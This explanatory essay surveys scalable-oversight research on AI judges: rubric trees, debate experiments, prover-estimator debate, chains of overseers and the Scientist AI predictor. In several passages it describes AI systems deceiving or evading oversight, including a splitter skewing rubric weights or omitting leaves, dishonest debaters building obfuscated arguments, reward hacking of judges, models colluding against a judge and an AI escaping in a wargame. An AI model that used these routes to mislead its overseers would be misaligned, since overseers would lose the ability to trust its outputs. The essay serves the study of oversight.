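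Gunjal and colleagues also compared two ways of using the criteria. In one, the judge checked each criterion separately and a formula added up the weights, as in PaperBench. In the other, the judge read the whole list and gave a single rating, which worked better overall. A rubric may therefore help more by showing the judge what to look for than by dividing its work. Separate verdicts still help oversight, because an auditor can see which criterion failed.

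Training can also improve a small judge. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, trained a 20-billion-parameter reasoning judge on 2.5 million examples. On a difficult test of choosing between two answers, it scored 64.3%, ahead of a specialized judge with 70 billion parameters (60.0%) but well behind GPT-5 (84.9%).

### Who writes the tree?

PaperBench had an unusual advantage, because the research was finished and its authors could say what mattered. Each tree still took several weeks from first reading to final approval. The researchers tried to get models such as o1 to write the trees, but the models were good only at summarizing papers and couldn't produce a reliable rubric from start to finish. People also had trouble reviewing the results because the trees are so complex. Today's models would write better trees, but that wouldn't make a large tree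 easier to review.

Superhuman research may have no human author who understands it and no reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues measured how much training suffers when the reference is missing. On medical questions, policies scored 23.9% when trained without rubrics and 35.9% with rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers, slightly above the 34.8% with rubrics by physicians. When the model wrote rubrics without seeing the references, the score was 32.0%, so about two thirds of the gain remained. This is fairly good news, although the model could probably have answered many of the questions itself.

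The criteria for common mistakes were less useful, and removing them left the policy's score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that predicting a model's mistakes often takes human intuition and expertise. A model may therefore be better at describing a good answer than at anticipating the flaws in a bad one, and oversight depends on anticipating flaws.

If a capable model has to write the tree, much of the risk moves from the scorer to the splitter. The splitter needs the broad knowledge that a narrow judge was meant not to need, and its output is a long document instead of a number. It could also mislead people without writing anything false. Changing the branch weights in the invented tree from 2, 1 and 2 to 4, 1 and 1 raises the same replication's score from 70% to 83%. With the original weights, leaving out the leaf about accuracy raises the score to 90% and hides the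 failure of the main claim. If the splitter and the policy are copies of one model, the policy may be able to guess, without any communication, which faults the tree will miss.

The splitter also makes claims that the judge never checks. Starace and colleagues designed their trees so that satisfying all the children of a node satisfies the node itself. The 20 trees have 2,902 nodes above the leaves, and each one depends on the claim that satisfying its children is enough. Research has no fixed rules like Lean's to guarantee this, so someone has to judge whether it is true.

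People who understand only part of a task can still contribute. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, experts say which answers are wrong instead of which one is right. A cardiologist might rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient has. These partial judgments are enough to estimate a model's accuracy. Suppose each question has $K$ options and an expert rules out one of the wrong ones at random. When the model is wrong, it has picked that option with probability $1/(K-1)$, so

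$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - (K-1)\,P(\text{the model picked the option that the expert ruled out})$$

If this happens on 5% of four-option questions, the model is right on 85% of them, and no one needs to know the correct answers to work this out. But the method needs a list of options that includes the right answer, and a research project rarely comes with one.

### Faults that no leaf catches

Some parts of an evaluation stay hard no matter how finely someone splits it. Novelty is one of the things to check in a research paper under recursive reward modeling, but "Is this new and worth knowing?" is not a small question. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) calls such tasks *fuzzy* because they have no clear criteria and experts may reasonably disagree about them. People make systematic errors on the hardest fuzzy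 tasks, so a judge trained on human labels would learn the same errors.

A whole project can also start from a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light waves. A tree for grading a measurement of the aether's properties could have included leaves for the instruments, the calculations and the write-up, and every leaf could have passed. Catching the mistake would have required a leaf to check whether the aether existed, which few people at the time would have thought to include.

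Other faults lie in how the parts combine. Suppose five tests each have a 10% chance of missing that a model is dangerous. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it once in 100,000 cases. But if they share an assumption that is false 5% of the time, and all of them fail when it is, the chance that all five miss the danger is at least 5%, or 5,000 times as high. Each report can be correct about its own test and error rate, and a conclusion that treats the errors as independent will still be far too confident. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that recursive reward modeling or debate will work for this kind of research in their current form, because neither has a good way to combine evidence whose errors are related. An argument can also have a flaw that checking each step separately doesn't reveal.

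The people who write the leaves may also fail to anticipate mistakes that only a machine would make. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI researcher that tests a model for scheming and names the file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the test to the model. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a human-written tree would probably have no leaf for it.

PaperBench needed a separate check for copying, because an agent that copied the original paper's code could satisfy many leaves of the rubric. The researchers searched the agents' logs for forbidden websites, reviewed the matches by hand, and disqualified 10 of 646 runs. The search could only find addresses on their list of forbidden sites.

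A reviewer with no list of criteria could notice any problem, but AI reviewers have not been good at this. *The Verification Bottleneck* reports that AI finds only 21% of the errors in research manuscripts. A tree helps by showing the judge where to look, but the judge may then not look anywhere else.

### Inspecting the split before there is an answer

Supporters of decomposition can reply that a split is easier to oversee than a verdict because people can inspect it before any answer exists, when the splitter can't adjust the criteria to excuse a particular flaw. Reviewers can take their time, and one careful review covers every later attempt at the task. Training might involve thousands of attempts, each of which would otherwise need its own trusted verdict. PaperBench, for example, had authors approve the trees in advance and never showed them to the agents.

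The reply works best for planned research. Someone writing a replication rubric knows what the experiments should find, but original research may produce a surprise that calls for checks nobody planned. Criteria general enough to cover any result are a poor substitute. When Gunjal and colleagues used the same short list of criteria for every question, such as correctness and concision, policies did worse than with rubrics written for each question. If the splitter adds leaves after seeing the result, it can again tailor them.

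Reviewers also find bad criteria more easily than missing ones. They can read a leaf and see that it is vague or wrong, but they have to think of an omitted leaf themselves. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* suggests having one model propose the split and another point out what the split leaves out. This helps because a missing criterion, like an objection to a proof, is easier to check than to find. It does not help if both models overlook the same criterion.

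*Recursive Oversight Decomposition*, a 2026 proposal, builds on the same idea for research done by very advanced AI. It would move oversight from the final output to how the evidence is divided. Each split would have to meet explicit criteria for "Scientific Completeness", intended to expose hidden assumptions and fragile findings. The proposal would combine several splits to reduce the bias of any one model.

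The proposal targets the right weakness, since inspection is worst at catching omissions. But a list of completeness criteria is itself a rubric, and someone has to make sure that it is complete. As with pooled judges, combining several splits helps only if the models that write them miss different things. The proposal is also still a design, with experiments suggested in formal mathematics and biology. Success in formal mathematics would be weak evidence that the proposal works in other research, because a proof checker can already confirm that the parts of a proof add up. Biology would be a better but slower test. *RSI for Science* points out that checking a claim in an empirical science can require a physical test that is noisy, delayed and expensive, so even a well-chosen check may be impossible to complete by reading.

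Developers could test a splitter more directly by planting known faults in finished research and having experts grade the small checks in place of the AI judge. Any fault that changed no verdict would then be a gap in the checks rather than an error by the judge. The test would cover only the kinds of fault that developers thought to plant.

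## Giving a weak judge a stronger critic

Whoever writes a tree of criteria has to anticipate the faults. A critic can instead read the finished work, pick the point that looks weakest and ask the judge to check only that. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a software project. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The model that wrote the change defends the function by tracing it step by step. The critic then disputes one step, a call to a library, and the model cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The judge then only has to look up a version number, without understanding the whole change.

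Irving and others proposed this method, called debate, in 2018. It is a form of decomposition in which two competing models decide which part the judge checks. It relies on objections being easier to check than to find, as they were for the DeepSeek judge of proofs. But it works only if the judge is strong enough to check them.

### Five pairs of models

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps. A stronger model proposed an answer. A second copy of that model, the critic, decided whether it agreed with the answer and argued for its view. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker judge labeled the answer correct or incorrect. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

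The tasks were 976 programming contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new grid. The judge saw the whole problem and the answer, so the critic couldn't help by revealing hidden information.

The researchers measured the judges by macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, let $TP$ be the number of times the judge gives it rightly, $FP$ the number of times it gives it wrongly, and $FN$ the number of times it should have given it but didn't. Then

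$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}, \qquad \text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{F_1(\text{correct}) + F_1(\text{incorrect})}{2}$$

If 75 of 100 answers are right and a judge approves everything, its accuracy is 75%. Its F1 is 0.86 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.43. Macro-F1 is a good measure here because judges that hear only a defense tend to approve more answers.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Solved alone (proposer, judge) | Gain in macro-F1 over one-sided defense |
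|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 68%, 59% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65%, 52% | −0.2 |

Debate clearly helped three of the judges. It had no detectable effect on the other two, although the experiment could have missed a gain of less than 3 to 5 points. Most of the improvement came from fewer wrong approvals, the more harmful kind of error. Gemini 3 Flash's wrong approvals, for example, fell from 18.3% to 8.3% of all verdicts.

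For the larger Qwen pair, debate's gain over one-sided defense depends on the prompt. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defense and construct its own test. When the researchers removed these instructions, the judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.77 with one-sided defense but barely changed with debate. The gain shrank to 7.3 points, so about half of the original gain came from a prompt that handicapped one-sided defense.

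### Checking an objection or repeating it

One of the programming problems asks for a tree of $n$ points in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given total. A point's subtree is the point itself and everything below it. The proposer's program rejected totals below $n$, but it should have rejected totals below $2n - 1$, the smallest possible. With three points, the smallest total is $3 + 1 + 1 = 5$, from a tree with one point on top and two directly below it. Without a critic, the Qwen judge retraced the examples in the problem statement and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge derived it independently, tried three points with a total of 3, found that the program would accept this impossible request, and rejected the program.

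In one case from the gpt-oss pair, the program was right for every input except 0, where it printed 4 instead of 1. The critic pointed to this input. The judge responded with a table of checks, one of which described a special rule for 0 that the program did not have, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. The next table shows both conditions. "Judge alone" means the judge saw the answer without any arguments. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking in the cases it got right.

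| Judge | Wrong verdicts, judge alone | Wrong verdicts, critic | Wrong verdicts, judge after debate | Checked, one-sided defense | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 22% | 11% | 12% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 9% | 8% | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 22% | 19% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 17% | 20% | 17% | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25% | 24% | 22% | 67% | 53% |

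The three judges that improved had critics that made far fewer mistakes than the judges did. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was hardly better than its own. Every proposer had a generation-verification gap, including the two whose criticism didn't help, so the gap alone was not enough to make criticism useful.

The evidence that judges need to check for themselves is weaker. Claude Opus read the transcripts and recorded whether each judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the code. No person verified its labels. Both conditions also failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which one mattered, or whether both reflect how capable the models are.

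After debate, the judges that improved were about as accurate as their critics. A developer who wanted only accurate labels could have used the critics' verdicts instead. A separate judge is worth having if the critic might mislead, but no critic in this experiment was trying to. Critics did make honest mistakes, wrongly rejecting 3% to 11% of the programs they saw. One critic skipped a line that updates a counter while tracing a correct program, then repeated the mistake after the proposer pointed it out. A judge that merely repeats its critic would pass on both honest and deliberate errors.

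### How little reasoning is enough?

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later speeches, the three judges that had improved reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. For the larger Qwen pair, this cut the cost per task from 5.9 cents to 2.1 cents. Adding a second model that defended its own answer didn't help, so the benefit came from independent criticism, not just from more text. Later speeches may still be useful in training, which this experiment did not include.

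A critic also adds little if the judge is already strong. When the researchers replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion-parameter model, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the larger judge could find most of the errors itself. A critic therefore helps most when the judge is too weak to find the errors but strong enough to confirm them.

A very narrow judge isn't a useful overseer if it can't check a claim, because it can only accept the claim or ignore it. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a minimum level of capability and report that the weakest judges checked least often and made more errors when they did. Qwen3-4B gained nothing even though it could write out its reasoning, so letting a judge reason isn't enough.

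None of the judges was scalar, so the minimum for a scalar judge is unknown. It probably depends on how much work the objection leaves to the judge. Confirming that $3 + 1 + 1 = 5$ takes very little computation, so a single pass may be enough. If an objection rests on a long program trace, the critic would have to write out every step, and the judge would have to notice if one was missing, as in the faulty trace.

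Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both conditions on a small labeled sample before relying on a critic. For superhuman work, developers would have to run this test on easier tasks and hope the result carries over.

### Human judges and AI judges

Earlier experiments on debate had mixed results. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues then tested weak AI judges on a wider range of tasks. When the judges could see everything the debaters could, debate did little better than having the judges answer directly. It sometimes made them less accurate, particularly when they were much weaker than the debaters or were the same model as the debaters.

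*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judges. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, with one assigned to defend the false statement. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose which statement they thought was true before reading the debate and again afterward. In all, 507 people took part in five versions of the experiment. About half of them began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed.

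Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, where a single model argued for one statement and the judges could question it, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance. However, the debate group started ten points lower than this one and finished only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's verdicts after the debate, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy more, from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having people discuss the question afterward didn't improve accuracy.

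The results for AI judges were more varied than the paper's title suggests:

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant at the 5% level. All the AI judges except Gemma also ended up far more accurate than the people. They probably knew many of the facts from training, so there was less for debate to correct.

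The researchers therefore also instructed AI judges to hold true or false beliefs about the topics. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4's hardly changed. Among the Sonnet judges given false beliefs, accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. But a judge told to hold a belief may keep it because it is following instructions, so this is a poor simulation of a person changing their mind.

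Gemma's fall in accuracy fits the idea that a judge needs a minimum level of ability. Gemma initially chose correctly in most cases, but it couldn't tell a good argument from a bad one, so it lost that advantage during the debate. The judge's task was harder in these debates than in those of Elasky and colleagues because one side always had to argue for a falsehood and the judge usually couldn't check a claim about history by calculation. These debates may therefore be a better guide to what happens when a critic is trying to mislead.

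The human result is also less certain than it looks. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that they knew was right most of the time. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers, which helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when those answers were wrong.

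### An argument with a flaw nobody can find

Even a judge that checks every small claim perfectly can fail if neither debater knows which claim to dispute. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated-arguments problem in *Debate update* and illustrate it with prime numbers.

Suppose a very large number $N$ is the product of two secret primes. A fast test can show that $N$ is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method finds them in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that $N$ is prime. To support this, it divides the possible factors up to $\sqrt{N}$ into 1,024 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly 1,023 of these claims are true. The honest debater knows that one is false, but it would have to find the factor to show which one. If the judge checks 100 of the claims at random, there is a 90% chance that all of them will be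 true.

The dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw is either, so questioning them more closely wouldn't help. If the judge requires the critic to name the faulty step, the dishonest debater would win. If the judge instead accepts "there must be a mistake somewhere", a dishonest critic can use the same reply against any long, correct argument.

A judge might reject this argument because finding factors is known to be hard. Barnes and Christiano found less obvious cases when people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could choose a related claim that was probably true if the debater's answer was right and had even odds of being true if it was wrong, argue that the claim supported the answer, and repeat. This produced a long argument containing false claims that the debater couldn't identify. Honest arguments were long too. Two had about 30 claims each when less than half of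 the argument had been written out, and judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to decide for the honest side.

The problem also affects iterated amplification and other methods that split up a question, because it doesn't depend on the judge being weak. It is probably less serious for short programs and puzzles, where one input can expose an error, than for a research project whose conclusion depends on hundreds of steps.

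### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond with a method that no longer requires the critic to find the flaw. One model, the *prover*, makes a claim and splits it into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, gives a probability for the original claim and for every possible combination of true and false subclaims. The prover then picks one subclaim and states whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. The models repeat this process on that subclaim until the remaining claim is small enough for the judge to decide.

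The prover earns points by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. In the intermediate rounds, an error is an inconsistency between the probability of a claim and the probabilities of its parts. In the last round, it is a disagreement with the judge. The prover also earns a small initial reward if its main claim agrees with a random draw from the estimator's probability for that claim.

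Suppose the dishonest prover splits the possible factors of $N$ into four ranges that are equally likely to contain the factor. The estimator gives each claim of "no factor here" a 75% chance of being true, and no chance that all four are true. These estimates are consistent with its view that $N$ isn't prime. If the prover picks a range and calls the estimate too low, it gains 0.25 when the claim is true and loses 0.75 when it is false. On average it gains

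$$0.75 \times 0.25 - 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0$$

Splitting the range again doesn't help, because the prover still can't locate the factor. After five such rounds there would be 1,024 ranges, and neither model would have had to find the false claim.

The estimator's strategy must also work for less tidy arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with limited extra computation can find probabilities that the prover cannot, on average, tell from the truth. The estimator repeatedly plays the prover against itself and adjusts the probabilities wherever the prover could exploit them. The extra computation is modest only if each claim has few parts. The paper's bound contains the factor $q\,2^{3q}$ for a claim with $q$ parts, so going from four parts to five makes that factor ten times larger.

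### What the proof assumes

An honest prover must also be able to win, and this requires an argument that doesn't depend too much on any one part. If each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the argument is *stable* with parameter $\rho$ when

$$P(\text{the conclusion is wrong}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. The claim becomes false only if at least a quarter of the favorable studies are wrong, so $\rho = 4$. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 4% chance of being false, even if there are hundreds of studies and their errors are related. An argument that fails if any of its 100 steps is wrong has $\rho = 100$, so a 1% chance of error in each step gives no assurance that the argument holds.

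Any split into $q$ parts has $\rho$ no larger than $q$, since the conclusion can change only if some part does. The method therefore saves substantial work only when $\rho$ is well below $q$. A large $\rho$ also weakens the incentive to be honest. An honest prover's guaranteed average score is $1/\rho^{d+1}$ for an argument split $d$ times. With five splits, that is $1/64$ if $\rho = 2$ but only $1/4{,}096$ if $\rho = 4$. The estimator has to keep the gains from dishonesty below this amount, and the computation it needs grows with the square of the precision. (These formulas come from a July 2026 revision, which corrected an error in the original theorem.)

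The method rejects honest arguments that aren't stable, which is safe but limits what it can approve. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) leaves open whether most real questions have stable arguments. In a reply, Beth Barnes objects that the method doesn't solve the original problem of telling a long, delicate and correct argument from an obfuscated one, because it rejects both. She acknowledges that the people in her experiments might have found sturdier arguments by using more independent evidence.

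The prover must also be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and the estimator must know what the prover knows. Irving says in the same discussion that a much stronger prover could hide flaws that the estimator couldn't defend against. Prover-estimator debate therefore needs two broad models of similar ability, even though the judge only settles one small question at the end. The judge must also answer that question reliably, because if it consistently misjudges claims of a certain kind, the prover can steer the debate toward those claims. So far the method is supported by a proof but has not been tested in experiments, and Brown-Cohen and Irving say that following it literally may be too restrictive for training.

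### Chains of overseers

A developer might try to avoid a large gap between judge and debaters by using a chain. A trusted model oversees one that is slightly stronger, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such chains would succeed. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent, and rated both with Elo scores, a system from chess. If their scores in a game are $E_G$ and $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

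$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Players with equal scores have even odds of winning. A player 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time, and one 200 points behind wins about 24%.

A model also has a general Elo score, which the researchers took from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. Some games favor the overseer, so an overseer whose general score is 400 points lower may be less than 400 points behind in a particular game. Suppose a game gives the overseer a 300-point advantage, and differences in general Elo otherwise carry over fully. An overseer that supervises a model 400 points stronger in one step is then 100 points behind and succeeds 36% of the time. If it instead oversees an intermediate model 200 points stronger, which oversees the strongest model, each overseer is 100 points ahead and wins 64% of the time, so both succeed 41% of the time. Four steps of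 100 points lower the figure to 33%, because every step has to succeed. If the game gives no advantage, two steps succeed 6% of the time, compared with 9% for one.

Engels and colleagues measured how models' scores in four games changed with general ability, then estimated how often a chain would succeed across a general gap of 400 points:

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
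| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden killer through discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot deliberate sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were hardly better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from general ability than overseers did, mainly because more capable attackers more often produced sabotage that worked. Success rates in all four games fell further when the chain had to oversee stronger systems.

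Debate leads partly because of how the game is set up. A judge who picks between two debaters at random is right half the time, so 51.7% is not strong evidence of skill. The main debate test also used short factual questions, and the debaters argued against each other as instructed. Engels and colleagues note that advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge, leaving it without a critic.

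## A capable predictor trained to have no stake in the outcome

Developers pair weak judges with critics, or arrange overseers in chains, because they suspect that a judge strong enough to grade hard work might have goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that a judge can be highly capable and still have no goals if developers change what they train it to do. The proposed design, the Scientist AI, centers on a Predictor that estimates the probability that statements are true. The Predictor is narrow in two of the five senses, its output and its training objective, but its knowledge is as broad as possible. LawZero, the nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio launched to build the system, goes further in its statement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) and denies any trade-off between accuracy and safety.

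### Claims and facts

Ordinary language models learn by imitating text, including boasts, flattery and lies, so they may also pick up the goals of the people who wrote it. Training on human approval then rewards them for pleasing people. The Scientist AI instead trains on records labeled as one of two kinds. Factual records hold direct measurements, program outputs or proven statements. All other records state that someone said something, with the source and date. "The deleted code never runs" would become "the coding agent wrote on March 3 that the deleted code never runs", which is true even if the code does run.

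The Predictor has to explain such records, and one possible explanation is that the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to treat the truth of each claim as a separate hidden variable, so that the Predictor learns to estimate what is true and not only what people say. Details about sources help with this estimate. Suppose people are three times as likely to make a claim if it is true than if it is false, and the Predictor starts with even odds. Ten independent reports multiply the odds by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. If all ten people copied one blog post, the odds rise only to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

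Training aims to make the Predictor approximate the Bayesian posterior, which nobody can compute exactly. Computing it would mean starting with a huge range of possible causal models of the world, giving more weight to those with short descriptions, and then reweighting each by how well it explains the data. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if its answers depend only on this evidence and not on what the answers would cause. An honest Predictor can still be wrong. For example, one trained only on nineteenth-century data might have assigned a high probability to the existence of the aether.

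The method assumes that the hidden variable will come to mean "true" and not "widely believed". The argument for this is that a single fact can explain measurements, translations and contradictory reports more compactly than a separate account of each speaker can. This argument is most convincing where there are many measurements, and weaker for the fuzzy research questions that most need a better judge, because most of the data on those is people's opinions.

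### One patch through the whole system

Suppose overseers want to assess the patch that deletes an untested block of code. The context $x$ contains the patch, a factual record that the tests passed, and a record that the coding agent claimed the file never exists when this code runs. The predictor scores the statement $y$, "the patch preserves every feature that users rely on". All the probabilities in this example are invented.

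The Predictor can answer in a single pass. The patch looks good and passed its tests, so it returns 0.90. It can also use the Explainer, a trained model that proposes intermediate statements for the Predictor to score. Because the context includes the agent's claim, the Explainer has to propose the truth of that claim as one of its statements. Call it $z$. The Predictor gives $z$ a probability of 0.60. It gives $y$ a probability of 0.95 if $z$ is true and 0.05 if $z$ is false. The new answer is the weighted average:

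$$Q(y \mid x) = 0.60 \times 0.95 + 0.40 \times 0.05 = 0.59$$

The overseers can now see why the score is low, and they can check whether any user has the file. With many intermediate statements, the system would sample sets of them along with their truth values and average the results.

The Explainer thus decomposes a question, as the writer of a rubric does, but it has one less way to mislead people because it doesn't choose the weights. The Predictor supplies every probability, and the rules of probability combine them.

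It doesn't remove the problem of omissions. If the agent had made no claim about the file, no rule would have required the Explainer to mention it, and the score might have stayed at 0.90. Training penalizes probabilities that contradict one another, which helps expose a bad link between stated steps, but it can miss an omitted step that creates no contradiction.

Before the system releases the score, a guardrail checks what the release might do. The designers name a harmful event $H$, such as "users lose data". The Predictor estimates the probability of $H$ if the score goes out and if the system stays silent, and the guardrail compares the two:

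$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{withhold}), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If $\Delta$ reaches a threshold $\alpha$, the system withholds the score. With $\alpha = 1$, it withholds any score whose release would multiply the odds of harm by 2.7 or more. Overseers who see a score of 0.59 probably won't merge the patch, so suppose that releasing the score raises the risk of harm from 1% to only 1.2%. Then $\Delta = 0.18$ and the system releases the score. The same test can vet an agent's actions. If the agent asks to merge the patch and merging would raise the risk from 1% to 20%, $\Delta$ is 3.2 and the guardrail blocks the merge.

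A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose a team will merge a patch only if the system predicts that the merge is likely. Predictions of 95% and 5% could then both be accurate, and the choice between them affects whether the team merges the patch. The Predictor should have no preference between them, so the design leaves the choice to ordinary program code with explicit rules that people can audit, such as a rule to choose the prediction that leads to less harm.

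### Why dangerous Predictors should be rare

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so if the Predictor underestimates harm, dangerous outputs could get through. Bengio and colleagues give three reasons why training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that underestimates harm in a harmful pattern.

The first is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated underestimates. They imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually makes healthy users ill. To allow this, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users, always in the same direction. If 1% of Predictors would make any one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, the share that would make all of them is

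$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$$

The second reason applies to Predictors that are still imperfect. A Predictor that exactly matched the Bayesian ideal would be honest, but training might produce dangerous versions before reaching that ideal. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of accuracy, because a Predictor can be slightly wrong in a vast number of ways and very few of them serve a particular harmful plan.

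The third is that training never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers. The dataset is fixed, and nothing that happens after an answer is given affects the training score. Developers may not even choose between saved versions by how well each one did in use. They can add later observations to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary records. The Predictor therefore learns to forecast what its answers would cause but is not rewarded for causing it. In the reward hacking experiments, by contrast, the policy received a higher reward for every output that misled the judge.

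Bengio and colleagues also define this property formally, as a symmetry. Roughly, training should treat two possible futures alike if they follow the same past and were equally likely at the outset. They illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, and published forecasts can influence the direction. A Predictor with this symmetry can't steer the number to +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull just as hard toward −5. But it could steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image, so the symmetry rules out only some goals. They require the symmetry of the training process, not of the finished Predictor, which may break it through ordinary errors.

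### What the theorem assumes

The safety theorem sorts Predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts, and let $C$ be the most that training can multiply that share within a band. Then, at every point in training,

$$P(\text{the Predictor is dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

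The proof takes only a few lines because it just averages over the bands. The hard part is showing that $C$ and $R$ are small, and nobody can compute either directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous Predictors within narrow bands. Finding many would refute the claim that $R$ is small, but finding none would not prove it. Sampling would be hardest among accurate Predictors, where it matters most, because almost no randomly initialized network predicts well.

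Bengio and colleagues offer the figure of $10^{-20{,}000}$ only to give a sense of scale, so it shouldn't be used to estimate $R$. The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, and one blind spot could cause all 10,000 errors at once, for example if a Predictor treats gradual encouragement of a delusion as harmless. If one Predictor in 1,000 in some band had this blind spot, $R$ would be at least 0.001, and with $C = 1{,}000$ the theorem would guarantee nothing. The Scientist AI's developers would not start from an existing language model, so it would not inherit dispositions from one, but gaps in the data could still push its errors in one direction.

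The argument also applies best to harms that require many errors. A judge of code might cause harm with just one, by approving a patch that contains a backdoor in a critical system. The argument gives little reason to think such an error would be rare, unless it required an extremely large underestimate.

"Dangerous" also has a technical meaning here. A Predictor is dangerous if, according to the Bayesian ideal, using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of harm by more than a set limit compared with never answering. A hazard that the data doesn't reveal would therefore not count. The overall safety case also assumes that the ideal Predictor would itself stay within the limit, which doesn't follow from checking each release. If 20 releases each raised the log-odds by 0.18 and the increases added up, the risk would go from 1% to about 27%, even though each release was well below the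 limit of 1.

Bengio and colleagues exclude several dangers from the theorem, including honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, deliberate misuse by people, malicious queries, agents built on top of the Predictor, and groups of Predictors that interact. Excluding honest mistakes is a serious limitation for superhuman work, because a judge with no bad intentions may still be unable to tell whether a proof or a research plan is right.

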